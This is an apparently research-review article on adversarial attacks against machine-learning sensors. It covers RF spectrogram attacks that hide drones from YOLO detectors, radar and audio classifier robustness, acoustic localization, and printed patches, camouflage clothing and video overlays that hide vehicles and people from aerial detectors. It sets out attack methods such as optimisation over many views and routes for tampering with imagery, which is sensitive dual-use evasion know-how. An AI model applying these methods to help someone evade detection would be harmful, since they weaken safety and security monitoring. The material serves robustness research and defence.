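The first tests used recordings, with the disturbance added on a computer. The table gives the average precision for the Mavic 2 Zoom, the drone the disturbance was meant to hide.

| What the attacker used | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
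| Random noise of equal power | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| The detector itself (white-box) | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| A substitute with the same architecture (grey-box) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Substitutes with all five architectures | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Substitutes with the other four architectures (black-box) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

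When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack made the targeted drone almost undetectable. The detector still found the other drones fairly well, though its mean average precision for them fell from between 0.96 and 0.99 to between 0.81 and 0.96. Against an architecture that the attacker had not used, the disturbance still reduced average precision for the targeted drone by a third to two thirds, while detection of the other drones hardly changed.

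Using several substitutes seems to have helped the attacker more than knowing the architecture. Averaged over the five detectors, the attack left 0.49 when the attacker had one substitute of the right architecture and 0.35 with substitutes of all five. Against YOLOv9, a disturbance built on the four other architectures did better than one built on another copy of YOLOv9.

But the black-box attacker in this test knew a lot about the target system. The substitute models were trained on recordings of the same drones, made in the same way, and used the same steps to turn signals into images. An outsider would have to guess how a manufacturer's system cuts up and scales its recordings, and the experiment did not measure how much less effective the attack would be if the guess were wrong.

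Gazit and colleagues concluded from the noise test that the failures come from the disturbance's shape, not its power. The size of the difference supports this conclusion, but the comparison favours the attack in two ways. First, the detectors had been exposed to random noise in training. Second, random noise spreads its power evenly across the band, while an optimised signal can concentrate its power where the drone transmits. A stricter control would use a signal with the same mix of frequencies as the disturbance but scrambled in time.

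Results for the other three drones were less uniform. With disturbances built on all five architectures, average precision for the Mavic Air fell to 0.04 on YOLOv5 but only to 0.80 on Faster R-CNN, and for the Matrice 600 it fell to 0.03 on YOLOv11 but only to 0.80 on YOLOv8. The attack had little effect on detection of the Mavic Pro by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, where average precision was still 0.90 and 0.92. On YOLOv5, mean average precision for the drones the attack was not meant to affect was 0.84, lower than for the Mavic Pro itself. The team describes the results for the other drones as typically similar, which is true of most combinations but not of these.

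### Results over the air

For the physical test, the researchers placed the drones 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiving antenna in an office and broadcast the disturbance from a separate transmitter. They set its power so that the disturbance reached the receiver at the same relative strength as in the digital tests. This time they measured the missed detection rate at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.4. Each cell shows the percentage of the Mavic 2 Zoom's signals that the detector missed, first without the attack and then with it.

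| Detector | 3 m | 5 m | 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 1.7 → 100 | 0.9 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 |
| YOLOv8 | 1.0 → 100 | 0.2 → 100 | 1.3 → 99.5 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.7 → 71.5 | 5.2 → 100 | 9.6 → 100 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.4 → 100 | 1.7 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9 → 90.3 | 2.9 → 90.7 | 7.6 → 87.5 |

Without the attack, the detectors missed too few signals for ordinary errors to explain these results. The disturbance still worked after transmission through a real room. Many attacks on radio classifiers have never been tested this way.

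The attack also appears stronger over the air than on recordings, where the same type of disturbance left an average precision of 0.23 to 0.54. Part of this gap is probably due to the different measures, because average precision also counts signals that score below the 0.4 threshold. Gazit and colleagues did not report over-the-air results for other thresholds, so it is unclear how many of the missed signals an operator could recover by lowering the threshold.

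The attack mostly left detection of the other drones intact. The largest increase in their missed detection rate was about 12 percentage points, from 3.9% to 16.0% with YOLOv11 at 5 metres. Faster R-CNN missed fewer of them during the attack at all three distances. The team had to make the recordings with and without the attack one after the other, and the other drones selected their channels automatically, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

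The test conditions were also easy for the attacker. The drones were switched on but not flying, so their distance and orientation did not change, and the Mavic 2 Zoom stayed on one fixed channel. Gazit and colleagues had built the disturbance using substitutes of all five architectures in the test, so they did not test it over the air against an unfamiliar architecture. They published over-the-air results for only one of the four drones, and did not broadcast an unoptimised signal of the same power for comparison. They call the work a proof of concept. It shows that a transmitted signal can hide a drone from detectors of this type, but hiding a drone flying hundreds of metres from a commercial receiver is much harder.

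### Jamming compared with adversarial signals

In counter-drone work, jamming usually means the defender attacks the drone's radio link. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a British system called AUDS that finds a drone with radar and cameras, then aims a strong radio signal at it to break the connection with its controller and force it to land. The whole process reportedly takes 15 seconds. Jamming requires no knowledge of machine learning, because it overwhelms the drone's receiver before any software can interpret the signal.

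A pilot could also jam the counter-drone system's receiver. Enough noise would mask the drone's signal, but it would also mask the other signals in the band, and the operator would see a bright smear across the spectrogram. In the Israeli experiment, the drone's signal was ten times stronger than the adversarial signal, so the receiver still recorded the drone clearly. The error arose when the detector interpreted the spectrogram.

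This makes an adversarial signal harder to notice than jamming but also more fragile. An optimised disturbance depends on what a particular type of model has learned, while noise works in much the same way on any receiver. A manufacturer that retrains its detector or changes how it draws spectrograms might weaken the attack without knowing about it.

The attacker also has to decide where to put the transmitter. The power of a radio signal falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, so if the transmitter stays on the ground while the drone flies towards the receiver, the drone's signal grows stronger relative to the disturbance. Gazit and colleagues found that the attack becomes less effective as this happens. A transmitter on the drone would keep the ratio between the two signals constant, but it could drown out the much fainter commands that the drone's own receiver picks up from a distant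 pilot. The experiment did not test whether the pilot could still control the drone during the attack.

### Signature libraries and unfamiliar signals

A pilot may not need an adversarial signal to evade a detection system if the drone transmits in a way the system has never recorded. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* explains that engineers build signature libraries by collecting signals from different drones. Matching against a library fails when a drone is a new model, has been modified, or uses a different method of communication. Learned models have the same problem if they can only assign signals to the classes they were trained on.

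One remedy is to detect any transmission first and then try to identify it. DroneShield, an Australian manufacturer, says that its RfAI-3 software does this. If a transmission matches a known drone, the software names the drone. If not, it creates a new signature, shows the transmission to the operator with an estimate of confidence, and can use the signature as a reference for similar signals later. The company planned to introduce the software on new hardware from the second half of 2026. These claims are the company's own, and the article gives no test results. Zhang and colleagues (2024), who study adversarial disturbances against wireless signal classifiers, cite academic work on the same idea, in which neural networks recognise when a signal belongs to a type missing from their training data.

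However, most unfamiliar signals are harmless. Military & Aerospace Electronics notes that the radio spectrum is busy and that an unknown signal may come from equipment unrelated to drones. An operator who sees every unidentified transmission in a city would have to ignore nearly all of them. Even when the sensor correctly detects a drone, it cannot determine why the drone is there.

A system that reports unknown transmissions might also limit what an adversarial signal can achieve. In the Israeli experiment, the drone's bursts were still present at nearly full strength, and a simple measurement of energy in the band would have registered them. Gazit and colleagues used such an energy detector to help label their training data. The attack would then turn a named drone into an unidentified signal instead of removing it from the screen. An operator might not look into one more unidentified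 signal, and nobody appears to have tested this combination.

### Radar classifiers and human movement

A radar creates the signal that it measures, which changes the attacker's problem. For an object that moves at speed $v$ directly towards the radar, the Doppler shift is

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. For a typical drone radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a drone approaching at 15 metres a second shifts the echo by 1,000 hertz. If the tips of its propeller blades move at 100 metres a second, they add shifts of up to about 6,700 hertz in both directions, because one side of the propeller moves towards the radar while the other moves away. A propeller with two blades that turns 100 times a second repeats this pattern 200 times a second. A bird's flapping wings produce a much slower rhythm.

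Gong and colleagues list 17 commercial drone radars, and the makers of 13 mention these micro-Doppler patterns as a feature for identifying targets, often together with the shape of the flight path. Gong and colleagues add that many details of automatic recognition are secret, so outsiders do not generally know which of these radars use a neural network or how they prepare its input.

The best-known robustness test of a micro-Doppler classifier, *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues, 2024), used 1,752 radar recordings of people doing six activities: walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. Swinging arms and legs produce Doppler shifts around the body's main shift, much as propeller blades do around a drone's. The team first presented the work at the International Radar Symposium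 in September 2022.

Two convolutional networks identified the activity correctly in 86% and 89% of the test recordings. An attack with full knowledge of each network then made a small change to each input, calculated in 20 steps along the gradient. Accuracy fell to zero for both networks, even though they had been trained with random noise as strong as the signal. Guessing would have been right about one time in six.

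The attacks transferred fairly well between the two networks, although their architectures differed. Changes calculated on one network reduced the accuracy of the other to 39% or 41%. But both had learned from the same recordings, and Czerkawski and colleagues point to shared training data as a reason such attacks transfer. The attacks would probably transfer less well if the attacker did not have the manufacturer's recordings.

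#### Ordinary shifts and adversarial training

The networks were also unreliable without an attacker. When the researchers shifted the recordings slightly in time and counted the worst result for each one, accuracy fell to 76% and 77%. In one example, a small shift changed the classification from "standing up" to "drinking". Shifts in frequency had a larger effect. When the researchers moved the signature of a person picking up an object away from zero speed, both networks classified it as walking with high confidence. They had apparently learned to recognize walking more by its average speed than by the pattern of limb movement. The experiment did not test a drone classifier, but one that relied on speed might mistake a hovering drone for something else.

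Training on adversarial inputs raised accuracy under attack from zero to 20% for one network and 40% for the other, but lowered accuracy on ordinary recordings to 79% and 84%. Adding recordings with shifted timing to the training gave accuracies of 32% and 35% under attack and 90% and 84% on ordinary recordings. This combined training worked better against an attacker who lacked access to the network and instead calculated the changes on one with the other architecture and standard training. The two networks then scored 86% and 80%, close to their normal accuracy.

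#### A different input

Changing the network's input worked better than changing its training. A Doppler-time spectrogram shows which speeds are present at each moment. Czerkawski and colleagues applied a second Fourier transform along the time axis and kept only the magnitudes. This produced a cadence-velocity diagram, which shows how often each speed recurs, such as the rate at which a walker's legs swing. The diagram doesn't record exactly when a movement happened, so a network cannot use that timing to classify the signal. The table gives the accuracy for both types of input.

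| Input and training | First network, normal | First network, attacked | Second network, normal | Second network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler-time, standard | 86% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Doppler-time, adversarial | 79% | 20% | 84% | 40% |
| Cadence-velocity, standard | 88% | 58% | 85% | 27% |
| Cadence-velocity, adversarial | 87% | 81% | 87% | 80% |

Attacks on this input also transferred poorly. When the team tested each of the two standard networks with changes calculated on the other, accuracy stayed at 85% and 79%. The input suits drones, whose propellers have a very regular rhythm, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Czerkawski and colleagues do not state whether they limited the attacker's change before or after the second transform. If they limited it afterwards, the same numerical limit may have allowed a weaker attack on one type of input than on the other.

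The researchers made all of these changes digitally, altering the network's input after the software had computed and resized the spectrogram. Successive blocks in their spectrograms shared three quarters of their samples, so a change that treats every pixel separately may not match any radar echo. The zero accuracy is therefore the network's worst case, and does not establish that a moving body or a transmitter could cause it.

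### Radar tests closer to drones

No published test of an optimised attack on radar recordings of drones appears to exist as of October 2026. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of methods for detecting drones, calls adversarial robustness an open problem. Several studies come close from different directions:

- Yang and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, attacked networks that recognise people by how they walk. Without access to the target network, their method made it give a chosen wrong answer more often than the next-best attack did, by about 7% on one collection and 4% on another.
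- Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, studied car radars, whose classifiers work on sets of reflecting points instead of spectrograms.
- *Tackling the effect of noise in the context of a neural network* (2025) did use radar signatures of drones and similar small targets, but tested simulated noise. The classifier kept an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false classifications, with 1 as the best value) above 0.9 over a wide range of noise levels.

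The noise result helps predict how well a classifier handles weak echoes from distant drones, but it gives little information about how well the classifier would withstand an optimised attack.

A physical attack on a radar is possible in principle. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) used one short-range radar to form an image and a second, placed near the target, to transmit towards the first. The researchers recorded the scene with and without the second radar and subtracted one recording from the other to isolate the attacking signal. This signal produced an extra peak that looked like a real reflection, so the imaging radar recorded a target that did not exist. The researchers often needed many attempts to get a usable signal, because the two radars had to be closely synchronised.

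Timing would be a serious difficulty for a drone pilot too. A radar calculates distance from the delay of the echo, and an error of one millionth of a second moves a false target by 150 metres. The passive radio receiver in the Israeli experiment has no such timing reference, so a disturbance that repeats in a loop could work. A pilot could instead try to alter the drone's own echo, for example by varying the speed of the propellers. But the propellers also have to keep the drone in the air, so the pilot has far less freedom than an attacker who can change every pixel of an image.

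### Sound classifiers

Sound classifiers usually work on spectrograms too. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) restricted the attacker to changes that resemble the effect of a different microphone or room. Their attack makes each frequency band louder or quieter by a fixed factor for the whole recording. It controls only 64 or 128 numbers, depending on the model, whereas a conventional attack could change every pixel of the spectrogram.

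Two widely used types of audio network still lost much of their accuracy on collections of everyday sounds, spoken commands and musical instruments. The optimised filters generally reduced accuracy more than filters found by random search, although for one network the difference on musical instruments was not statistically significant. At the loosest limit, the attacker could have removed all sound by silencing every band, but the search did not reliably find this solution. A better search might therefore reveal larger weaknesses.

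Training on such filters made the networks more robust, but it took up to ten times as long and, at the stronger settings, slightly reduced accuracy on unchanged recordings. None of the collections consists of drone sounds. However, air absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, so distance filters a drone's sound in roughly this way. For a drone-sound classifier, the experiment may be more informative about ordinary errors caused by distance or a new microphone than about attacks, because an attacker would have difficulty placing a filter between the drone and the microphone.

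### Drones that locate themselves by sound

*On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization* (Shor, Baskin and Bronstein, 2025) studies an attack on a drone that works out its position indoors from the sound of its own propellers. The sound reflects off the walls to microphones around the drone, and a neural network estimates the position from the pattern of echoes. The results cannot be applied to acoustic drone detection, because the network works with a known sound in a room whose acoustics it has learned, while an outdoor counter-drone system has to distinguish an unfamiliar drone from traffic, wind and birds.

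The attacker in this study has full knowledge of the network and one loudspeaker in the room, which plays a repeating mixture of tones whose loudness the attacker optimises. As with the radio attack, the same sound has to work wherever the drone is, because the attacker does not know its position in advance. The attacker also matches the rhythm of the sound to that of the propellers, since the drone could easily detect a different rhythm.

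Shor and colleagues measured position error as a fraction of the room's length. The strongest attack raised the average error from just under 5% to 37.4%, or from about half a metre to nearly four metres in a room 10 metres long. In a square room, always guessing the middle would give an error of roughly 29% or 41%, depending on how one combines the two directions, so the attacked network was about as useful as that fixed guess. Raising the volume beyond a certain point or searching for the best loudspeaker position added almost nothing to the error. In some tests but not others, the attacker could also make the network output one chosen position wherever the drone was.

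The attack added less error when there was background noise. With the strongest noise in the study, the error rose from 14.7% without an attack to 35% with one, an increase of about 20 percentage points, compared with 32 in a quiet room. Shor and colleagues correctly emphasise that noise hardly changes the error under attack, but the increase was smaller because noise alone had already made the drone less accurate.

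They also proposed a defence in which the drone delays the rotation of all its propellers by a small, known amount. This delays the drone's own sound but not the sound from the attacker's loudspeaker. The drone then compares two moments at which its own sound should be identical, so any difference must come from outside. By repeating this for many delays, it can reconstruct the attacker's sound and subtract it, which brought the error back below 6% even for the strongest attack.

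The drone would have to stay almost still for the several seconds that the reconstruction takes, because its echoes change when it moves. The method also assumes that the attacker's sound repeats steadily. Shor and colleagues argue that an attacker could not react fast enough to follow the changing propellers, but they did not test an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. They simulated the sounds for both attack and defence in two dimensions, using a learned model of each room's acoustics and a known drone orientation. The experiment used no flying drone or real loudspeaker.

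## Printed patterns that hide objects from cameras

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to fool a camera-based model. A patch on a car roof changes every picture taken of the car from above, and it needs no electronics. Radio and radar classifiers are harder to attack because the attacker has to transmit a signal at the right power, and often at the right moment.

Researchers have mostly tested these patches on vehicles and people seen from above, as a drone would see them. There is very little evidence on whether the patches can hide a drone from a camera on the ground.

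### Optimising one pattern for many views

An attacker who edits digital images can calculate a new change for each one. A printed pattern stays the same while the camera moves and the light changes, so its designer simulates those changes during the search:

1. The software picks a training image that contains a vehicle, then resizes, turns and tilts the patch so that it appears to lie on the roof.
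2. It changes the brightness and contrast at random, and sometimes adds noise or imitates the effect of a printer.
3. It runs the model on the result and calculates how each part of the patch affects the vehicle's score.
4. It alters the patch slightly to lower the score, then starts again with another image.

After thousands of rounds, details that help in only one view have largely cancelled out. In symbols, the search looks for

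$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L_{adv}\big(x \oplus t(\delta)\big)\right]$$

where $\delta$ is now the patch, $t$ is a random combination of size, angle and lighting, $\oplus$ means pasting the patch into image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images and combinations. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

A single pattern designed to work in every view is much weaker than a pattern made for one image. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the difference with 2-metre-wide patches in 24 simulated images of vehicles seen from directly above. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes around objects.

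| Patch | Vehicles the model lost | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One for each image, any colours | 100% | 47.0% |
| One for each image, printable colours | 100% | 26.2% |
| One for all images, any colours | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| One for all images, printable colours | 41.7% | 3.0% |

A patch made for one image stops the model from recognising parts of the vehicle that the patch does not cover, but a patch that has to work on every vehicle mostly hides the part it covers, much as a plain sheet might. Pictures in which a small patch hides a whole vehicle from the model are therefore weak evidence of how well printed patches work, unless the same patch also works on other images.

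### What printing, resolution and blur remove

The higher the camera, the less detail of the pattern reaches the model. When each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground, a square patch 1 metre wide spans 50 pixels and contains 2,500 in total. When each pixel covers 10 centimetres, the same patch spans 10 pixels and contains 100. A stripe 4 centimetres wide then shrinks from two pixels to less than half a pixel and blends with the stripes beside it.

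In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres from a height of about 40 metres. The patch is a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells, each about 8 millimetres wide, so each pixel averages about 50 cells. At that height the patch is about 36 pixels wide in the image, compared with 71 from 20 metres and 24 from 60 metres. To account for this loss of detail, the team blurred the patch in every round of the search, which forced the attack to rely on coarse shapes.

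A slanted view makes the patch appear even smaller. From 60 degrees off the vertical, a patch on a flat roof appears half as long in one direction. The drone's movement also blurs the patch. A drone flying at 10 metres a second travels 10 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which smears the image over five pixels at 2 centimetres per pixel.

Printing changes a pattern's colours. To measure the change, Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each result with the requested colour. The median difference was 14.4 on a standard scale where 1 is roughly the smallest difference people notice. The printed colours were also 46% less saturated on average. Many earlier designers added a penalty for colours that are hard to print, but they usually based it on a general list of colours instead of measurements from their own printer.

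Designers also penalise abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, because fine speckle prints poorly and cameras can't resolve it from a distance. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the strength of this penalty for strips placed around a car. The strips reduced the detector's confidence in the car by 33% with no penalty, 81% with a moderate penalty, and 47% with a very strong one, which left the strips almost uniform in colour. These figures come from digital images, so a smoother pattern can be more effective even before it is printed.

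### Early tests on aerial images

Research on aerial patches began with simulation. In 2020, Richard den Hollander and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, adapted a method for hiding people from surveillance cameras. Van Etten (2022) writes in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* that their patches may be quite effective at hiding aircraft, but notes that the team had not tested them in the real world or even projected them realistically onto the aircraft. The patches were also less effective at greater viewing distances.

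Du and colleagues released their work in 2021 and presented it at a conference in January 2022. They put printed patches on and around real cars, accounted for distance and atmospheric conditions, and reported that the attack still worked. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues also tested printed patches in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). According to Shrestha and colleagues, Hartnett's team found the attack substantially harder to carry out from overhead than in the settings of earlier studies, and suggested that the real threat may be smaller than those studies implied.

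### Sheets on the roof and strips on the ground

Woo and Lee compared patches on a car with patches beside it. They trained YOLOv3, an older version of the YOLO detector, on overhead pictures of cars, then attacked it with full access to the model. One patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof. The others used strips 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide on the ground, either three around the car or one on each side. A pattern beside a car can work because detectors also use the surroundings, such as road texture and shadows, to recognise vehicles.

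In the digital tests, the detector's average precision without a patch was 0.56. The table also gives the average fall in the detector's confidence, measured by its objectness score.

| Placement | Pattern | Average precision | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | Random | 0.20 | 29% |
| Roof | Optimised | 0.06 | 73% |
| Roof | Optimised with simulated weather | 0.04 | 54% |
| Three strips | Random | 0.27 | 21% |
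| Three strips | Optimised | 0.07 | 86% |
| Three strips | Optimised with simulated weather | 0.05 | 79% |
| Two strips | Random | 0.40 | 16% |
| Two strips | Optimised | 0.11 | 67% |
| Two strips | Optimised with simulated weather | 0.06 | 66% |

On the roof, a random sheet lowered average precision nearly three quarters as much as the optimised sheet did. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the optimised patterns. The confidence scores support this, but the average precision for the roof patch does not.

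Their conclusion about weather also depends on the measure. They found that adding simulated rain, fog, snow and other effects to the search did not help, because the resulting patches reduced confidence less. But those patches led to lower average precision in all three placements, including when the test images contained weather effects. An attacker who cares more about missed vehicles than confidence scores might therefore benefit from simulating weather.

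In the physical tests, cameras filmed real cars from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. Each ratio is the car's average objectness score with the patch divided by its average score without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. From 40 metres, the roof sheet gave ratios between 0.20 and 0.34, and the strips gave 0.43 and 0.75. From 60 metres, the roof sheet gave 0.21 in one shaded test and 0.51 and 0.75 in two tests in sunlight. If a car normally scored 0.9, a ratio of 0.34 would lower its score to 0.31, but a ratio of 0.75 would lower it only to 0.67, which is above a typical threshold of 0.5.

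Shrestha and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical attacks. That description fits the strips well, since they reduced confidence the most in the digital tests but lose their effect if they are slightly out of place or partly hidden. The roof sheet moves with the car, and from 40 metres it reduced confidence by 66% to 80%, close to the 73% in the digital test.

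These physical figures may come from Du and colleagues' paper, which the table's caption cites. If so, the two papers do not independently confirm each other. The table also leaves out results for a random printed sheet, which the digital tests show can matter a great deal, and how often the detector missed a car.

### Decals in colours a printer can produce

Shrestha and colleagues compared each patch with an ordinary-looking decal of the same size. They built a simulated city with ten vehicles, used seven to optimise the patches, and kept a box truck and two pickups for testing. The test set contained 2,534 views, taken from heights of 19 to 63 metres and at angles from directly overhead to 70 degrees off the vertical. They had full access to one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, and one object detector, RetinaNet. They used nine other models to test whether the patches transferred.

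The table shows how often each model failed to detect a vehicle that it had detected in the clean image. Both decals were 2 metres wide, and the optimised one used only colours that the team's printer could produce.

| Model | Type | Optimised decal | Ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| CLIPSeg, asked to find "a car" | Segmentation | 43.3% | 32.6% |
| FCN | Segmentation | 19.3% | 1.2% |
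| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt | Segmentation | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| UPerNet with Swin | Segmentation | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| FCOS | Object detector | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| RetinaNet | Object detector | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8 | Object detector | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Object detector | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The decal hardly affected the object detectors, including the one the attacker had full access to. The 5.3% for FCOS would be misleading on its own, because almost any decal produces that effect, whether or not it is optimised. The effect on the segmentation models varied widely. DeepLabv3 was by far the most vulnerable, but Shrestha and colleagues note that it also found an unusual share of the vehicles in clean images.

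#### The effect of the colours

The experiment mainly tested how much weaker an attack becomes when it uses only printable colours. The team optimised three patches with the printer's measured colours and three with an evenly spaced set of digital colours, keeping all other settings the same. The printable patches were clearly stronger against three of the seven segmentation models. They were 12 percentage points weaker against CLIPSeg, and also weaker against two of the four detectors. The other results were too close to show which set was stronger.

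More saturated palettes worked about as well as the measured one, and the number of colours had no consistent effect, so neither the lower saturation nor the smaller number of colours explains this result. But when Shrestha and colleagues tested three palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and saturation but different hues, success against SegFormer-B0 ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. The particular hues seem to matter, though nobody yet knows why. The team optimised only one patch for each of these palettes, so smaller differences between them could be due to chance.

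Requiring the patch to resemble a plausible decal weakened the attack more. In a matched test with patches 1.2 metres wide, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% with unrestricted pixels to 0.1% when the patch had to be coarse, printable and close to a reference design.

#### Height, angle and the physical test

With the camera almost directly overhead, the printable decal hid 69.1% of vehicles from SegFormer-B0 at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18.2% at 30 to 40 metres, 6.7% at 40 to 50 metres and 3.6% above that. Average success also fell as the camera's view moved away from the vertical, from 28.9% within 10 degrees to 7.4% between 30 and 40 degrees and zero beyond 60 degrees. Success varied less with the time of day, from 10.8% to 17.4%. All of these rates come from tests on only three vehicles in clear simulated weather.

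The team then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. They converted each camera distance into the flying height at which a full-size vehicle would look the same size. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched the heights in the simulation. The detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal.

No successes in 21 attempts does not prove that the true rate is zero. With $n$ independent attempts and no successes, the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

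$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which gives 13.3% for 21 attempts. That is slightly above the 12.1% that Shrestha and colleagues give as the comparable rate in the simulation, so the photographs do not establish a gap between the simulation and the physical test.

Even this bound may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and pairs from the same position are likely to have similar results. If each position counted as a single attempt, the upper limit would be about 35%. The decal did hide a vehicle in one photograph taken from an equivalent height below the simulated range, which fits the pattern of stronger attacks at close range. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

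### Clothing for changing drone viewpoints

People are harder to camouflage than cars because they bend, turn and wear loose clothes. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern for a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and optimised it on a 3D model of a moving person. During optimisation, they varied the model's pose, size and lighting and rendered it from all sides. An image generator produced the pattern, and a penalty kept its colours close to common military ones such as jungle green and desert yellow.

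Unusually, the search also judged success by how much it reduced the overlap between the person's true position and any box labelled "person", rather than only by how much it lowered the detector's confidence that it had found a person. Yan and colleagues argue that a well-placed box can reveal someone even when its confidence score is low.

In simulation, a pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN hid the person from that detector in 93% of cases. It also worked well on Mask R-CNN and FCOS (both 96%) and RetinaNet (90%), but less well on SSD (78%), YOLOv8 (66%), YOLOv9 (56%) and YOLOv3 (40%). When the search did not vary the person's size, success on Faster R-CNN fell from 93% to 59%.

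The model used to optimise the pattern mattered just as much. A pattern optimised on YOLOv8 hid the person from YOLOv8 in 67% of cases but from YOLOv9 in only 14%. In this second test, an earlier method, UV-Attack, did better than Yan and colleagues' method on five of the eight detectors, although they state that theirs consistently outperformed earlier ones.

Yan and colleagues do not report how often the detectors missed a person in ordinary clothes, but their results for older patterns give some indication. Faster R-CNN missed the person less than 4% of the time with several of these patterns, so ordinary misses cannot explain the 93%. But SSD missed the person at least 25% of the time with every pattern in the comparison, which suggests that its 78% includes many misses that would have happened without the pattern.

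The simulated viewpoints were only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, which leaves out views from almost overhead. At 18 degrees, a drone 100 metres from the person would be about 31 metres higher than them. The team also had one person wear the printed clothes while a drone filmed from varying distances and angles. They report that the clothes remained effective against five detectors. Their success rate counts every frame in which the detector did not find the person, including any it would have missed without the pattern. A test with one person also cannot show how well the clothes would work on others.

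### Changing the image inside the system

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 TNO study, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf got much stronger results by adding a pattern directly to recorded video instead of printing it and filming it. Ground-based cameras had recorded seven military vehicles, a pickup truck and a sport utility vehicle, each driving in circles at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres. The team trained YOLOv3 to find the vehicles, then designed one faint pattern, called a universal perturbation, to add to every frame. It covered the whole image and changed each pixel by no more than about 3% of the brightness range.

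They optimised the pattern on an infantry fighting vehicle and the sport utility vehicle, then tested it on the other seven. In daytime thermal video, average precision for these seven vehicles fell from a mean of 0.62 to 0.02. The median reduction was 97%, consistent with the figure of more than 95% given in the summary. The effect was smaller in the other two sets of recordings, with mean reductions of 87% in night-time thermal video and 75% in visible light.

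Another pattern, optimised only on vehicles 1.5 kilometres away, reduced average precision by a mean of 89% at seven other distances. (The summary gives a median of over 95% for this test too, but the median in the detailed results is 90%.) Random noise of the same strength reduced average precision by only 1%, and a shuffled version of the pattern reduced it by 16%, so the optimised arrangement of the pixels caused most of the reduction.

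Distance weakened this attack far less than it weakened the simulated decal, which became almost useless over a few tens of metres. A printed patch shrinks in the picture as the camera moves away, while an overlay added inside the system covers the same pixels at any distance. The overlay is also never printed or viewed through a lens or bad weather.

However, van Lier and colleagues explain that the attacker needs the complete model to design the pattern. The model might come from an insider, a theft, captured equipment or a freely available copy. The attacker must also alter the images between the camera and the model to use the pattern, for example through a malicious software update, a compromised supplier or physical access during maintenance. The researchers consider such an attack unlikely because military systems have several layers of security, though its consequences could be severe.

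A printed pattern requires no access to the target system. An attacker can put a printed sheet on a car without knowing which drone will fly over, and encrypting the drone's video will not remove the pattern. Encryption, access controls and checks on software updates can help against the faint overlay, which requires altering the video. An attacker who can do that could also freeze the video or black it out, but the operators would notice. With the overlay, they still see an apparently normal picture while the software detects nothing.

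The overlay hides every vehicle, which could make operators suspicious if they expect to see some traffic. It also adds fine detail that ordinary camera optics might not produce, so a frequency analysis could reveal it, and the compressed video could be larger. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the sensor. The pattern designed for daytime thermal video reduced average precision by only 39% at night and 29% in visible light, and the pattern designed for visible light had almost no effect on thermal video.

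### Patches that are easier to find than vehicles

Van Etten questioned whether a conspicuous patch counts as camouflage, since a defender could train a second model to look for patches. He pasted ten patterns from earlier research into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.999.

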